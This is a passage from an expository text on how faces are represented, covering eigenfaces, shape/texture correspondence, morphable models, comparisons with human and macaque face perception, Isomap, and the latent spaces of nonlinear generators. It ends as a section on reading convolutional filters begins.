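Turk and Pentland wanted to avoid the "black box" of neural networks so that they could understand and debug their system. Eigenfaces help to some extent, because an engineer can compare a reconstruction with the original photograph and see that the system has lost someone's glasses or received a picture of a dog. The comparison shows what information the weights keep, but not what caused a particular weight to change. Turk wrote that the method could not distinguish changes in pose, expression or imaging conditions from changes in identity.

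By 2013 he thought it was time to stop using eigenfaces, even as a baseline, because more robust methods had long surpassed them. Face recognition systems now generally use deep neural networks, whose weights are much harder to interpret than a set of eigenfaces.

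## Experiments that align the faces first, and comparisons with human and monkey perception

Eigenfaces come from applying PCA to pixel values, and either the PCA or the pixel values could cause the ghosting. In the 1990s, several researchers kept PCA but replaced the pixel values with numbers that refer to the same point of the face in every photograph, such as the tip of the nose. If blends of these numbers look like single faces, the pixel values caused the ghosting.

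### Shape and texture

Shifting, turning and resizing whole photographs is not enough to line up two faces. Beymer (1995), in *Vectorizing Face Images by Interleaving Shape and Texture Computations*, pointed out that most recognition systems aligned two or three features, such as the eyes, and left the others misaligned because people's faces have different proportions. If the eyes of two portraits coincide but one mouth is 12 pixels lower than the other, the average of the portraits has one pair of eyes and two mouths. If we enlarge one portrait until the mouths coincide, the eyes no longer do.

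What we need is a correspondence, a record of which point in one image matches which point in another. Ian Craw and Peter Cameron introduced a technique of this kind for faces in 1991. We choose a reference face, usually an average. For each pixel p of the reference, we find the matching point in a photograph I and write down how far away it is, horizontally and vertically. This list of displacements, d, is the face's shape. We then take the brightness at each matching point and put it back at the reference position:

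t(p) = I(p + d(p))

The result, t, is the face's texture. It shows the person's skin, eyebrows and shading on a face with the proportions of the reference.

PCA is then run separately on the shapes and the textures. To build a face from its weights, we add up the shape components to get d and the texture components to get t, and then move each brightness t(p) to the position p + d(p). This last step, which eigenfaces lack, allows a change in a shape weight to move the eyes. It also makes the finished picture nonlinear in the weights, although the shape and the texture are each linear in theirs.

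The images with one bright pixel show how much this can help. In a row of 100 pixels, PCA on the pixel values again finds 99 components of equal size. If we first align the images to the one with its bright pixel at position 50, every image has the same texture, and its shape is a single displacement between −49 and 50. One component then accounts for all the variance, its weight gives the position of the bright pixel, and averaging the images with bright pixels at 10 and 20 gives an image with one at 15. But we had to specify that the bright pixels in different images correspond, because the program could not have learned this from the covariance matrix of the pixel values.

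### Fifty faces out of 83

In *A separated linear shape and texture space for modeling two-dimensional images*, Vetter and Troje (1995) found the correspondence automatically. They made greyscale pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with controlled lighting, from three-dimensional scans of volunteers aged 20 to 40. The volunteers wore no glasses or earrings, the men had no beards, and the researchers removed all the hair from the pictures.

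To match a face with the reference, they used optical flow, a method for tracking points from one frame of a film to the next. Shashua and colleagues calculated how the brightness of a photograph changes after a small shift by a and b. Optical flow uses the same equation to find a and b from the change in brightness at each point. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the program also smooths the displacements across neighbouring pixels. The equation is accurate only for small shifts, so the program starts with coarse versions of the two images and refines the match at increasing resolution.

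Vetter and Troje started with 83 faces and picked 50 that had no visible matching errors. About 15 of the others were obviously mismatched, and the rest had small errors. Blends of the chosen 50 looked like faces, and the program could also put one person's texture on another person's shape. Faces built by varying the components looked human near the average and changed smoothly into something else as the weights became extreme. These results apply to correctly matched faces and don't measure how often a program can find the correct match. Even on these very uniform pictures, the program matched only 60% of the faces without visible errors.

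The early components were also easier to describe than eigenfaces usually are. Vetter and Troje displayed each component by adding it to the average face in steps of two standard deviations. The first two shape components changed the size of the face and its apparent gender together. The third and fifth turned the head, and the fourth changed a narrow head into a wide one. The first texture component moved the light from above the face to below it, and the second darkened the eyebrows and the area around the chin, probably because some of the men had not shaved closely. Vetter and Troje found the later texture components much harder to describe.

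A component's name still only describes some pictures. Size and gender vary together in the first two shape components because women's faces are smaller on average, so neither component controls size alone or gender alone. Vetter and Troje wrote that a full interpretation would require looking at how the 50 faces are distributed along the components. With only 50 images, an eigenvalue must be less than about 45% of the one before it to count as different under Szwagier and Pennec's rule, so some neighbouring components may be arbitrary mixtures.

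The lighting component can be partly checked against something outside the PCA, because a lamp can physically move. But Vetter and Troje had tried to keep the lighting constant. PCA ranked the remaining lighting differences first because they caused the most variance in the textures, which does not make them important for telling people apart.

In a harder test, the researchers tried to reconstruct each of the 50 faces from shape and texture subspaces computed from the other 49. Eleven reconstructions looked very similar to the original, and about as many looked very different. Most of the rest were similar, but people took them for someone else, mainly because of very small differences around the eyes. So the subspaces contained plausible faces, but often not the right one. This is hardly surprising with only 49 faces to combine, and a larger collection might do better.

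### Pixels and correspondence on the same photographs

Vetter and Troje's blends look better than the double-lipped averages of Bregler and Omohundro, but the two studies used different pictures. We need to test both methods on the same faces to find out whether correspondence explains the improvement.

Vetter and Troje (1996), in *Representation of human faces*, compared pixel values with a representation that separates shape from texture. They tested how well a few principal components could reconstruct the faces, and how well a simple linear classifier could tell men from women. The separated representation had advantages on both tests. PCA and the classifier were linear in both cases, so the improvement came from what the numbers represented.

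Correspondence also helps a system identify people. Craw and Cameron showed in 1991 that PCA recognises faces better if researchers first warp every face to an average shape.

Hancock, Bruce and Burton (1997) also found, in *A comparison of two computer-based face identification systems with human perceptions*, that PCA recognised faces much better after they separated shape from texture and then combined the two sets of weights. They noticed that some ordinary eigenfaces contain several copies of a feature, even though the eyes were in the same place in every photograph. PCA has to use such images to represent mouths and noses at different heights.

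### Three-dimensional face models

Correspondence removes the ghosting but not every kind of curvature. Take a point on a head at a distance r from the vertical axis of rotation and at an angle φ from the front. If the head turns by θ, a distant camera records the point at the horizontal position r sin(φ + θ). Averaging the positions for a frontal view and a view at 60° gives

½ [r sin φ + r sin(φ + 60°)] = cos 30° · r sin(φ + 30°)

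The average looks like a view at 30°, except that every point is 13% too close to the axis, which makes the head too narrow. For two views 10° apart, the error is only 0.4%. This is why Vetter and Troje could find reasonable components for head orientation among faces that all looked roughly straight ahead. A straight line in their shape space would poorly describe a head turning from one profile to the other, and nearly all the points visible in one profile are hidden in the other.

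A morphable model avoids this by storing faces in three dimensions and treating rotation separately. In *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, Blanz and Vetter (1999) fitted such a model to a single photograph and then changed the face, for example by making the person look heavier or thinner, or making them frown or smile. According to Blanz's *Face Recognition based on a 3D Morphable Model*, the model was built from 200 laser scans, each matched point by point to a reference face. Each scan has 75,972 points, with three coordinates and three colour values per point, and PCA is run separately on the coordinates and the colours.

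To fit the model to a photograph, the program draws a face, compares it with the photograph pixel by pixel, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It adjusts the weights on the components and 22 other numbers, including three angles for the head, two for the direction of the light, and the focal length of the camera. A penalty discourages faces far from the average. In a test on 1,940 photographs of 194 people in varying poses, the program used the fitted weights to identify 95.9% correctly from a single stored image of each person.

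All 22 of the additional numbers have a clear meaning, because engineers wrote the equations for rotating a head and lighting a surface. The component weights don't have clear meanings like this. To control expressions, Blanz and his colleagues scanned a face with different expressions, matched the scans to the neutral face, and added the differences to the model as new directions, rather than searching the existing components for a smile. They could label a new direction "smile" because the person was smiling in the scan used to make it.

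### Supplying the correspondence

In all these models, a weight on a shape component has a consistent meaning because each number in the list describes the same point on every face. PCA does not produce this consistency, so people or a matching algorithm must supply it, and both have limits.

Placing points by hand is slow, and Craw and Cameron marked 76 on each face. Automatic matching can go wrong even on part of a face. Beymer reports that other researchers fitted templates to 60 images of eyes and rated 19 of the results "poor" or "no fit". Blanz's fitting program still needed six to eight hand-placed points to start.

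Beymer's own program alternates between estimating a face's shape and its texture. Two faces are easier to match if they have similar textures, but the program can only measure a face's texture after matching it. So it guesses the shape, uses the guess to move the features into their standard positions, and describes the result as a weighted sum of stored textures. This sum is a picture that resembles the new person but has the standard shape. The program then matches the photograph with that picture to get a better estimate of the shape, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. PCA is one way to describe the stored textures, so it can help find a correspondence, but only after someone has marked features on the stored faces by hand.

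Some parts of a face cannot be matched exactly between images. Blanz notes that lips and eyebrows form lines, so we can tell how far a lip has moved up or down but not which points along it match. Other parts have no match at all, such as teeth that appear when someone smiles, an example given by Hancock and colleagues. Glasses, a beard or a hand in front of the mouth cause the same difficulty, as do the parts of a head that disappear when it turns. Moles and scars have a definite place on one face, but Blanz says a sum of other people's textures cannot reproduce all of them, so the program copies them from the photograph.

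Matching corresponding points cannot align a collection of mixed objects, because some of the objects have no such points in common. We can match the nose tips of two people, and perhaps of a person and a dog, but no point on a bicycle corresponds to a nose tip.

The choice of points also determines which differences between faces count as shape. Beymer's points do not record the thickness of lips and eyebrows, so his model treats differences in thickness as texture. Lighting and the depth of the face also affect the texture. Another researcher could mark more points around the mouth and get different components from the same photographs.

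### Comparisons with human ratings and memory

A component that does not correspond to a named feature might still correspond to something people notice when they look at faces. In *Face processing* (Hancock, Burton and Bruce, 1996), 34 students each saw 87 photographs of young men and rated how easy it would be to spot each man at a train station. About ten minutes later, in a surprise memory test, they saw all 174 photographs in the collection and rated how sure they were that they had seen each one before.

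The men who seemed easy to spot were easier to recognise (a correlation of 0.49) and less likely to be falsely remembered (−0.40). But how well people recognised a face they had seen was almost unrelated to how well they rejected the same face when they had not seen it (−0.08).

Hancock and colleagues then ran PCA on the photographs with only the eyes aligned, on the textures, and on the positions of 35 landmarks. The texture components predicted false memories well, while shape helped to predict only correct recognition. False memories generally depended on early components and correct recognition on later ones. Shape and texture therefore seem to affect human memory differently, which supports separating them. The individual correlations deserve more caution, because the researchers used stepwise regression to choose among 40 candidate predictors (the first 20 components, each with and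 without the sign of its weight) using data on 174 faces. With those numbers, the procedure tends to exaggerate how well the chosen components predict.

The ordinary eigenfaces in this study mostly reflected hair. The first and third seemed to depend on the length of the fringe, and the second and fourth on hair that covered only one side of the forehead.

The 1997 comparison also tested whether PCA predicts memory for faces or only memory for photographs. It used photographs of 50 men with a neutral expression and with several others. Participants first saw neutral photographs. In the memory test, some saw the same photographs again, while others had to recognise the men with different expressions.

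The researchers gave computer systems a similar task. Each system stored the 50 neutral faces and tried to recognise photographs of the same men with other expressions. The researchers then correlated each system's confidence about each face with how well people recognised it. Besides PCA, they tested graph matching, which places a flexible grid on the face and compares the patterns of light and dark around each grid point.

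| System | People saw the same photograph | People saw a different expression |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on pixels | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| PCA on texture | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| PCA on shape | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| PCA on shape and texture | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Graph matching | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The researchers counted a correlation as significant if it reached 0.24. Texture PCA matched human memory better than pixel PCA in both conditions. But every version of PCA matched it less well when people had to recognise a face with a new expression, even though the computer always did that task. Graph matching did about equally well in both conditions. Hancock and colleagues conclude that PCA depends on properties of the picture that stay the same from one photograph of a person to the next.

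An accident supports their explanation. The PCA system completely failed to recognise one man, and the researchers later discovered that they had scanned his photograph in mirror image. Human observers had not noticed the reversal, and graph matching still recognised him. The researchers suspect that PCA failed because of a slight difference in brightness between the two sides of the picture.

To measure how similar the faces looked to people, 80 other volunteers sorted the 50 neutral faces into piles. Half of the volunteers saw the faces with hair and half without. The researchers compared the piles with the distances between faces in each computer system. Separating shape from texture again improved the match, but all the correlations were small. The correlations for PCA were clearly lower when people could not see the hair, probably because hair takes up many pixels.

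Their shape components also show that a component can have a clear meaning but be little help in identifying people. The researchers animated each component by distorting an average face. The first made the head nod, although all the men were supposed to be looking straight at the camera. The fourth and fifth made it shake and tilt. The researchers left these three out of the comparison because head angle is little help in telling people apart. They could choose which components to exclude only by watching the animations and recognizing head movements they already knew.

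More recent work with morphable models found better agreement. Jozwik and Kriegeskorte (2021) asked people to judge how similar two faces were and whether they showed the same person. The distance between the faces in the Basel Face Model, a three-dimensional model built with PCA, explained both kinds of judgement "surprisingly well". In a comparison with 14 alternatives, it was competitive with the best deep networks. Leopold, O'Toole and colleagues had earlier found, in *Prototype-referenced shape encoding revealed by high-level aftereffects*, that looking at one face for a few seconds biases how people see the next one, and that this bias is specific to the first face's position in a morphable face space.

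Neither result shows that perception depends on the particular components. The distance between two faces is the same whichever perpendicular axes we use to measure it, just as rotating a map does not change the distance between two houses on it. People's judgements may therefore follow distances in the PCA space without depending on the direction of any component.

### Face cells in monkeys

The same question arises for the most striking evidence for these models, which comes from macaque brains. Macaques' temporal lobes contain small regions called face patches, where many neurons respond mainly to faces. Chang and Tsao (2017) report in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* that each of these cells fires at a rate proportional to a face's position along one straight line in a many-dimensional space.

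They built the 50-dimensional space by separating shape from appearance, their word for texture. The first 25 dimensions are principal components of the positions of facial landmarks, and the other 25 are principal components of the images after warping the landmarks to their average positions. According to Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code*, the team showed two monkeys 2,000 faces from this space and recorded from 205 cells.

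If f is the list of 50 numbers for a face, a cell's response is

r = c · f + c₀

where c₀ is a constant and c is a list of 50 coefficients that gives the cell's preferred axis. For example, suppose there are only two dimensions and a cell has c = (3, 4) and c₀ = 0. The face (2, 1) produces a response of 10, and so does the face (6, −2). The two faces may look quite different, but the difference between them is perpendicular to the cell's axis, so this cell does not respond to it.

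A second cell with a different axis would respond differently to the two faces. With enough cells, we have enough equations to solve for f, and we can draw the face from f. Chang and Tsao did this with the responses of the 205 cells. Science News' *Brains encode faces piece by piece* reported that the reconstructed image looked almost exactly like the one the monkeys had seen.

This is good evidence that the cells carry information about faces in a simple form, and that shape and appearance are useful coordinates for describing it. It is tempting to conclude that the monkey's brain computes principal components. Fierce Electronics described each cell as tuned to one of the 50 axes, which would amount to that. But the equation allows c to combine all 50 dimensions, and it works equally well in other coordinates. If R is any rotation of the space, then

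(Rc) · (Rf) = c · f

We could replace the 50 components with rotated mixtures of them, rotate every cell's axis in the same way, and predict the same responses. Individual query and key numbers in a language model are arbitrary for the same reason. The recordings therefore support a linear code in this space, but not the particular axes that PCA chose.

The division between shape and appearance has stronger support, because a rotation that mixes the two would change the results. To measure a cell's preference, researchers compare the length of the shape part of its axis, S, with the length of the appearance part, A:

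(S − A)/(S + A)

The index is 1 for a cell that responds only to shape and −1 for one that responds only to appearance. *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation* describes the result as two distinct groups of cells, one for shape and one for appearance. Rotating the 25 shape dimensions among themselves leaves S unchanged, so even this finding does not favour one set of shape components over another.

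In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject as unsubstantiated the claim that Chang and Tsao had "cracked the code". Neuroscientists had long known that face cells in monkeys fire at different rates for different individuals, and had already proposed that many cells represent a face together. In Rossion and Taubert's view, nobody had seriously defended the rival idea of a single cell for each familiar person. Their objection is mostly about novelty and does not apply to the linear relationship between the responses and the coordinates.

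Artificial image networks, which start from pixels, can also reproduce part of the pattern. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* applied the same 50 dimensions and the same index to the units of such networks. The units resembled the cells in the front face patches but not those in the middle ones. So a cell that prefers appearance and responds along an axis need not have received shape and appearance as separate inputs.

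Later recordings put limits on the equation. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that the earlier evidence for the axis code came only from unfamiliar faces. It reports that the later part of the cells' response was weaker on average for familiar faces, and describes codes for perception and memory that the same cells use at different times.

*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, from 2026, tested whether a cell has the same axis for faces and for other objects. It described all the pictures by the activity of a layer in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, because objects such as chairs have no facial landmarks. The axes fitted to the responses to objects were uncorrelated with those fitted to the responses to faces. At first the cells used the object axis for faces too, which would help detect a face. About 100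 milliseconds after the picture appeared, they switched to axes that varied more from cell to cell and could help tell one face from another. A single list c therefore describes a cell's response only for one kind of picture and one period of time, and a face component that predicts the cell's firing after the switch may not predict it before.

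## Nonlinear face models: realistic blends, unnamed coordinates

A morphable model blends faces well because people or a matching program first identify which points correspond. Researchers use nonlinear models to try to get realistic blends from the photographs alone. Bregler and Omohundro took this approach with lips, keeping every step of the blend on a learned surface.

### Distances along a chain of images

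Four points lie on a half circle of radius one, at 0°, 60°, 120° and 180°. Neighbouring points are 1 apart. In a straight line, the first point is 1.73 from the third and 2 from the fourth. Measured by moving from neighbour to neighbour, those distances are 2 and 3. These new distances exactly match those between −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on a number line, so one coordinate describes all four points, and equal steps along it are equal steps in the angle. PCA on the same points needs two components, which account for 77% and 23% of the variance.

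Isomap applies this idea to images. *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) describes its three steps. The program first links each image to its nearest neighbours, measured by pixel distance. It then computes the length of the shortest route through these links between every pair of images. Finally, it places the images in a space of few dimensions so that the straight-line distances between them match the route lengths as closely as possible.

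The last step is an old technique called classical multidimensional scaling. Let S be the table of squared distances between n images, and let H = I − 11ᵀ/n, which subtracts averages. The program computes

B = −½ HSH

Each entry of B is the dot product of two centred positions. If v is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue λ, then √λ · v lists the images' positions along one axis. For the four points on the half circle, B has a single nonzero eigenvalue, 5, which gives the four positions above. If we fill S with ordinary pixel distances instead of route lengths, this step gives the same result as PCA, so Isomap differs from PCA only in the distances it uses.

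The change matters for images because, as with the shifted Gaussian bumps, pixel distances level off once two features no longer overlap, while route lengths keep growing. With hops of one standard deviation, the route length is about 2.7 for a shift of four standard deviations and 5.3 for a shift of eight. Hopping does not help with the images that have one bright pixel, because each is equally far from all the others and has no nearest neighbour.

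### 698 pictures of one head

The best-known test of Isomap used 698 computer-generated pictures of a single face, each 64 by 64 pixels. The pictures differed only in how far the head turned left or right, how far it tilted up or down, and the direction of the light. The program received the pictures in no particular order, without these three values, and linked each picture to its six nearest neighbours.

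Isomap found three dimensions. The first axis had a correlation of 0.99 with the left-right angle, another 0.90 with the up-down angle, and the third 0.92 with the lighting direction. The squared correlations show that a straight-line fit to the matching axis accounts for 98%, 81% and 85% of the variation in these factors, respectively. According to Tenenbaum and colleagues, PCA detected neither the three factors nor their number, and tended to overestimate the number of dimensions.

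This is much stronger evidence than a convincing-looking eigenface, because the researchers compared the axes with values recorded outside the analysis. But they needed those values to call an axis "left-right angle." They also ran Isomap on 1,000 handwritten 2s with no recorded factors. They named the two main axes by looking at the digits, and decided that one changed the bottom loop and the other the top arch.

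The axes also match the factors partly by luck. If the left-right and up-down angles had contributed equally to the route lengths, each axis could have mixed both movements, as in Donoho and Grimes's layout of the disk positions.

### Short circuits and gaps

Isomap's main weakness is that it can link the wrong points. The standard example is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Two points on adjacent turns may be close together in space but far apart along the sheet. If the program links them, every route that uses this shortcut will be too short.

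Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, showed how easily this can happen. They added noise to the original 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, with a standard deviation of 2% of the data's smallest extent. The neighbourhood size that had worked before now produced a badly folded sheet. They argued that a much smaller neighbourhood would not solve the problem, because it could break the sheet into disconnected pieces, and that choosing the right size required knowing the shape the method was supposed to discover.

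In their reply, Tenenbaum and colleagues unrolled equally noisy data correctly by reducing the neighbourhood radius from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.6. They also described how to choose the radius without knowing the shape, by trying a range of values and looking for one that leaves few points disconnected and lets a flat layout closely reproduce the route lengths. With 1,000 points, this worked when the noise was below about 12% of the gap between the turns, and with 2,000 points the limit rose to 20%. They conceded that the problem remained open when the noise was too high for any radius to avoid shortcuts.

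They reported that the face pictures tolerated far more noise, up to 70% of each pixel's standard deviation. This is probably because each picture has 4,096 pixels. Independent noise in that many pixels adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so it hardly changes which pictures are nearest to one another.

A collection can also have too few pictures. Isomap's guarantee applies only as the number of images grows without limit, and Tenenbaum and colleagues warn that strongly curved or unevenly sampled data may need an impractically large number. The guarantee also requires that the manifold can be flattened, without stretching, into a convex region. If the collection had no frontal views lit from the front, the region would have a hole. Routes between pictures on opposite sides of the hole would have to go around it, and Isomap would place those pictures too far apart. The guarantee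 also excludes a full circle, because we cannot lay it flat on a line without cutting it.

### How many dimensions do the pictures have?

Because the 698 faces have three known factors, other researchers have used them to test methods that estimate the number of dimensions. One such method, local PCA, runs PCA on an image and its nearest neighbours. If the neighbours evenly fill a flat ball of d dimensions and radius one, the first d eigenvalues are each 1/(d + 2) and the rest are zero. The method chooses the d whose pattern is closest to the computed eigenvalues.

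Curvature disturbs this pattern by moving some of the variance from the first d eigenvalues to later ones. Gilbert and O'Neill (2023), in *CA-PCA*, worked out roughly how much moves and put it back. For each candidate d, they add

(3d + 4) / (d(d + 4)) × (sum of the later eigenvalues)

to each of the first d eigenvalues before comparing them with 1/(d + 2). They also charge a penalty of twice the sum of the later eigenvalues, so that the method cannot explain everything as curvature.

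In their example, the eigenvalues are 0.21 and 0.15. For one dimension, the corrected first eigenvalue is 0.21 + 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.42, which is 0.09 above its target of 0.33. For two dimensions, both targets are 0.25 and the combined difference is 0.11. Without the penalty, the method would choose one dimension. The penalty adds 0.30 to the score for one dimension and nothing to the score for two, so the method chooses two.

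Gilbert and O'Neill ran the method on the 698 faces and on two artificial sets of the same size. The first set was random points from a three-dimensional cube, which has limits in each direction, as the head's movements do. The corrected method gave almost exactly 3 for this set, and ordinary local PCA gave slightly less. The second set was images of random noise, and the two methods agreed on it. The researchers took this as evidence that the correction does not simply produce low numbers and that its result for the faces was sound.

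Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, disagree sharply with Gilbert and O'Neill about the same faces. Their own code for the curvature-adjusted method gave an estimate of 25.7, and local PCA gave 10.1. A maximum-likelihood method, which relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, gave 4.3, and a method that uses only each image's two nearest neighbours gave 3.5. Differences in code or in the number of neighbours could explain the conflict. In the survey's tests on artificial shapes, both PCA-based methods also got worse by more than the others did when the curvature varied from place to place.

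The estimate also depends on the size of the pictures. *Local Linear Regression on Manifolds and its Geometric Interpretation* (2012) applied the maximum-likelihood method to shrunken copies of the faces. The method gave 3 every time for pictures 7, 14 or 21 pixels on a side, and 4 for pictures 28 pixels on a side. Estimates for one artificial head range from 3 to 26, so someone who did not already know the answer would have little reason to settle on three factors.

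### From coordinates back to images

Tenenbaum and colleagues found that straight lines between distant points in the Isomap layout corresponded to natural-looking changes in the images. But Isomap assigns coordinates only to the images it receives, and it has no formula for drawing the face at a new point.

Wang, Zhang and Kou (2003), in *An Analytical Mapping for LLE and Its Application in Multi-Pose Face Synthesis*, supplied such a formula for a related method, locally linear embedding. This method describes each image as a weighted sum of its neighbours and looks for coordinates that preserve the weights. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate curved function of three coordinates to each pixel's brightness. To draw a new view of a head, they chose a point between the known ones and evaluated all the functions there. About 20 photographs of a person were enough once they had chosen the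 type of function using larger sets from other people. Several of the faces had visible flaws, which Wang and colleagues attribute to changes in expression and other factors as the head turned.

An autoencoder learns the coordinates and the drawing formula together. It consists of two networks. The encoder e turns an image x into a short list of numbers z = e(x), called latent coordinates, and the decoder g turns z back into an image. Training adjusts the weights of both to reduce the total squared error

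Σᵢ |xᵢ − g(e(xᵢ))|²

If both networks are linear, their best solution is the subspace that PCA finds, and blending two codes again gives a pixel average. With a nonlinear decoder, a straight line in z can become a curved path through images.

We can write such a decoder by hand for the row of 100 pixels with one bright spot. Let z be a single latent coordinate, and let the brightness of pixel k be

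ReLU(z − k + 1) − 2 · ReLU(z − k) + ReLU(z − k − 1)

This is 1 when z equals k, falls steadily to zero as z moves one place away in either direction, and stays at zero beyond that. Setting z to 10 or 20 gives a spot at that position. Halfway between these two images, at z = 15, the model gives one bright spot at position 15, whereas PCA would give two half-bright ones. Every pixel's brightness is still a weighted sum of hidden units, but each hidden unit bends at a different value of z, so the spot can move.

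Training does not guarantee a decoder like this. If no training image had a spot between positions 10 and 20, another decoder could fade out the spot at 10 while fading in one at 20, with the same training error. Later face generators reduced this problem by training on the whole latent space. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the decoder (called a generator) receives random latent coordinates, and a second network tries to distinguish its images from real photographs. The generator therefore has to produce a realistic face from almost any point it is likely to receive, including points between two faces.

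Newer image generators are often diffusion or flow models, which start with a large list of random numbers and change it into an image in many small steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting numbers determine the image, so they can serve as latent coordinates, although the list is not short. Blending them takes some care. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and the average of two independent draws has variance ½. The halfway point is therefore about 29% shorter than a normal starting point, and training includes hardly any starting points that short. A common remedy is to move along an arc instead:

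z(θ) = cos θ · z_A + sin θ · z_B

Since cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, the variance stays at 1 from A (θ = 0°) to B (θ = 90°).

Common measures of blend quality assess either realism or smoothness. The Fréchet inception distance compares blended images with real photographs, using the averages and covariances of features from an image-recognition network. Perceptual path length adds up how much the picture changes from one frame to the next, also measured with a network's features. Neither tests whether a latent coordinate controls one thing, so a sequence in which the head turns while the light moves and the person gets older could do well on both.

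### The same faces in different coordinates

Suppose a decoder draws a head at any angle θ between 10° and 70°, and its single latent coordinate is the angle itself. A second decoder uses s = θ² as its coordinate and takes the square root before drawing. The two decoders produce the same set of faces, but they blend them differently. Halfway between the 10° and 70° heads, the first draws a head at 40°, while the second draws one at 50°, because the average of 100 and 4,900 is 2,500. Both blends are realistic, and the photographs don't determine which is the correct halfway face.

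If h is any smooth, invertible change of the latent coordinates, replacing z with h(z) and the decoder g with g(h⁻¹(·)) leaves every image the same. This freedom is much larger than the parameter symmetries of a ReLU layer, which only reorder and rescale units. Zhang and Zha, in *Principal Manifolds and Nonlinear Dimension Reduction via Local Tangent Space Alignment*, point out this freedom for manifolds in general and suggest fixing the coordinates by requiring the data to be spread evenly over them. *Rehabilitating Isomap* (2020) describes recovering a particular set of coordinates as only one way to state Isomap's goal.

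If points must be evenly spread, a single coordinate is fixed except for its direction, but two or more coordinates can still vary in other ways. For example, we can spread points evenly over a disk and then rotate each one about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The points are still evenly spread, but every straight line through the centre has become a spiral.

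Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any distribution of two or more independent latent coordinates, infinitely many invertible changes mix every coordinate with every other and leave the distribution exactly as it was. Many researchers had hoped that training a model to have statistically independent coordinates would make each one stand for one real factor, but the proof shows that independence alone does not guarantee this.

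The bell curve is the easiest case. Let z₁ be the angle of the head and z₂ the position of the lamp, both rescaled to be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent bell-curve variables with variance 1. Raising u₁ turns the head and moves the lamp at once, but a decoder that uses u₁ and u₂ can still produce the same faces with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled photographs is enough to determine which decoder is right.

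A trained model could still separate the factors despite the theorem. Its architecture or training method may favour one version, and factors in real photographs may not follow a distribution with this much symmetry. But the theorem means that a match between coordinates and factors has to come from such assumptions or from additional information, such as labels for the angle of some of the heads.

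### Distances that do not depend on the coordinates

Some quantities are the same in all these versions. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2018), in *Latent Space Oddity*, proposed measuring distances in latent space by how much the image changes. Let J(z) be the decoder's Jacobian, the table of how fast each pixel changes as each latent coordinate increases. A small step δ changes the image by about Jδ, and the squared length of that change is

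δᵀ M(z) δ, where M(z) = J(z)ᵀ J(z)

M is called the pulled-back metric because it carries distances between images back to the latent space. The length of a path z(t) is the integral of √(żᵀMż), where ż is the velocity of the latent coordinates. If we change coordinates with h, whose Jacobian is H, a step δ becomes Hδ and the metric becomes H⁻ᵀMH⁻¹. The H's cancel, so the path's length doesn't change.

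Suppose the image of the turning head changes by the same amount c for every degree. The path from 10° to 70° then has length 60c, whether the model stores θ or θ². The face halfway along the path is at 40° in both cases, so the two models now produce the same blend.

A decoder can also give a misleadingly short path across a region without training images, where nothing ensures that it draws real faces. Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore used decoders that give each pixel both an average brightness μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z). The expected metric is then

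M = J_μᵀ J_μ + J_σᵀ J_σ

If the decoder's uncertainty rises steeply at the edge of the data, the second term penalizes leaving the region of known faces.

The metric makes distances comparable, but it depends on how we measure changes between images. If we compare pixels, moving a lamp may count as a larger distance than turning a head. The metric also doesn't provide axes or names, since we can't tell from the distance between two faces which latent direction corresponds to a smile.

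### PCA inside a generator

PCA does badly on the pixels a face generator produces, but *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can find useful directions inside the generator. StyleGAN, one of the generators they studied, uses a small network to turn random input into a list of numbers, w, and then generates the image from w. The researchers sampled many of these lists and ran PCA on them. To edit a face, they added a multiple of a principal component to its w and generated a new image from the result.

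Some components changed the picture in ways people could describe, such as turning the head. The researchers got more specific controls by applying a component only in certain layers of the generator. PCA found the components without labels, but people had to look at the edited pictures, choose the useful combinations of component and layers, and name them.

Averaging the lists for two faces, w_A and w_B, is as linear as averaging eigenface coordinates. But the generator then produces a new image from that average, so it can put the eyes in one place instead of showing them in two. Linear methods can therefore work well on faces when a nonlinear step then turns the combined numbers into an image. Vetter and Troje's separate shapes and textures worked for a similar reason, since a program warps them together at the end.

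Being able to edit faces with a component doesn't prove that it represents a separate factor. As with eigenfaces, components with nearly equal eigenvalues may be arbitrary mixtures. Someone who calls a component "age" after looking at a few edits may also not notice that it adds glasses.

### What the decoder costs

A model that blends faces realistically is much harder to read than a set of eigenfaces. For pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, a model with three eigenfaces consists of those three pictures and the average face, or 16,384 numbers. A small decoder that turns three latent coordinates into pictures of the same size through two hidden layers of 512 units has about 2.4 million parameters. We can also reorder and rescale its hidden units without changing the faces it produces.

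We also cannot show the effect of a latent coordinate in one picture, as we can for an eigenface. Raising the coordinate changes different pixels depending on where the eye already is. This lets the decoder move the eye, but the rule for which pixels to change is spread across the decoder's weights, so we would have to interpret a deep network to understand it.

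## Trained networks taken apart: when weights can be read

Parts of some deep networks are fairly easy to read. The clearest case is the first layer of a convolutional image classifier, where one of the filters might be

[−1, 0, 1; −1, 0, 1; −1, 0, 1]

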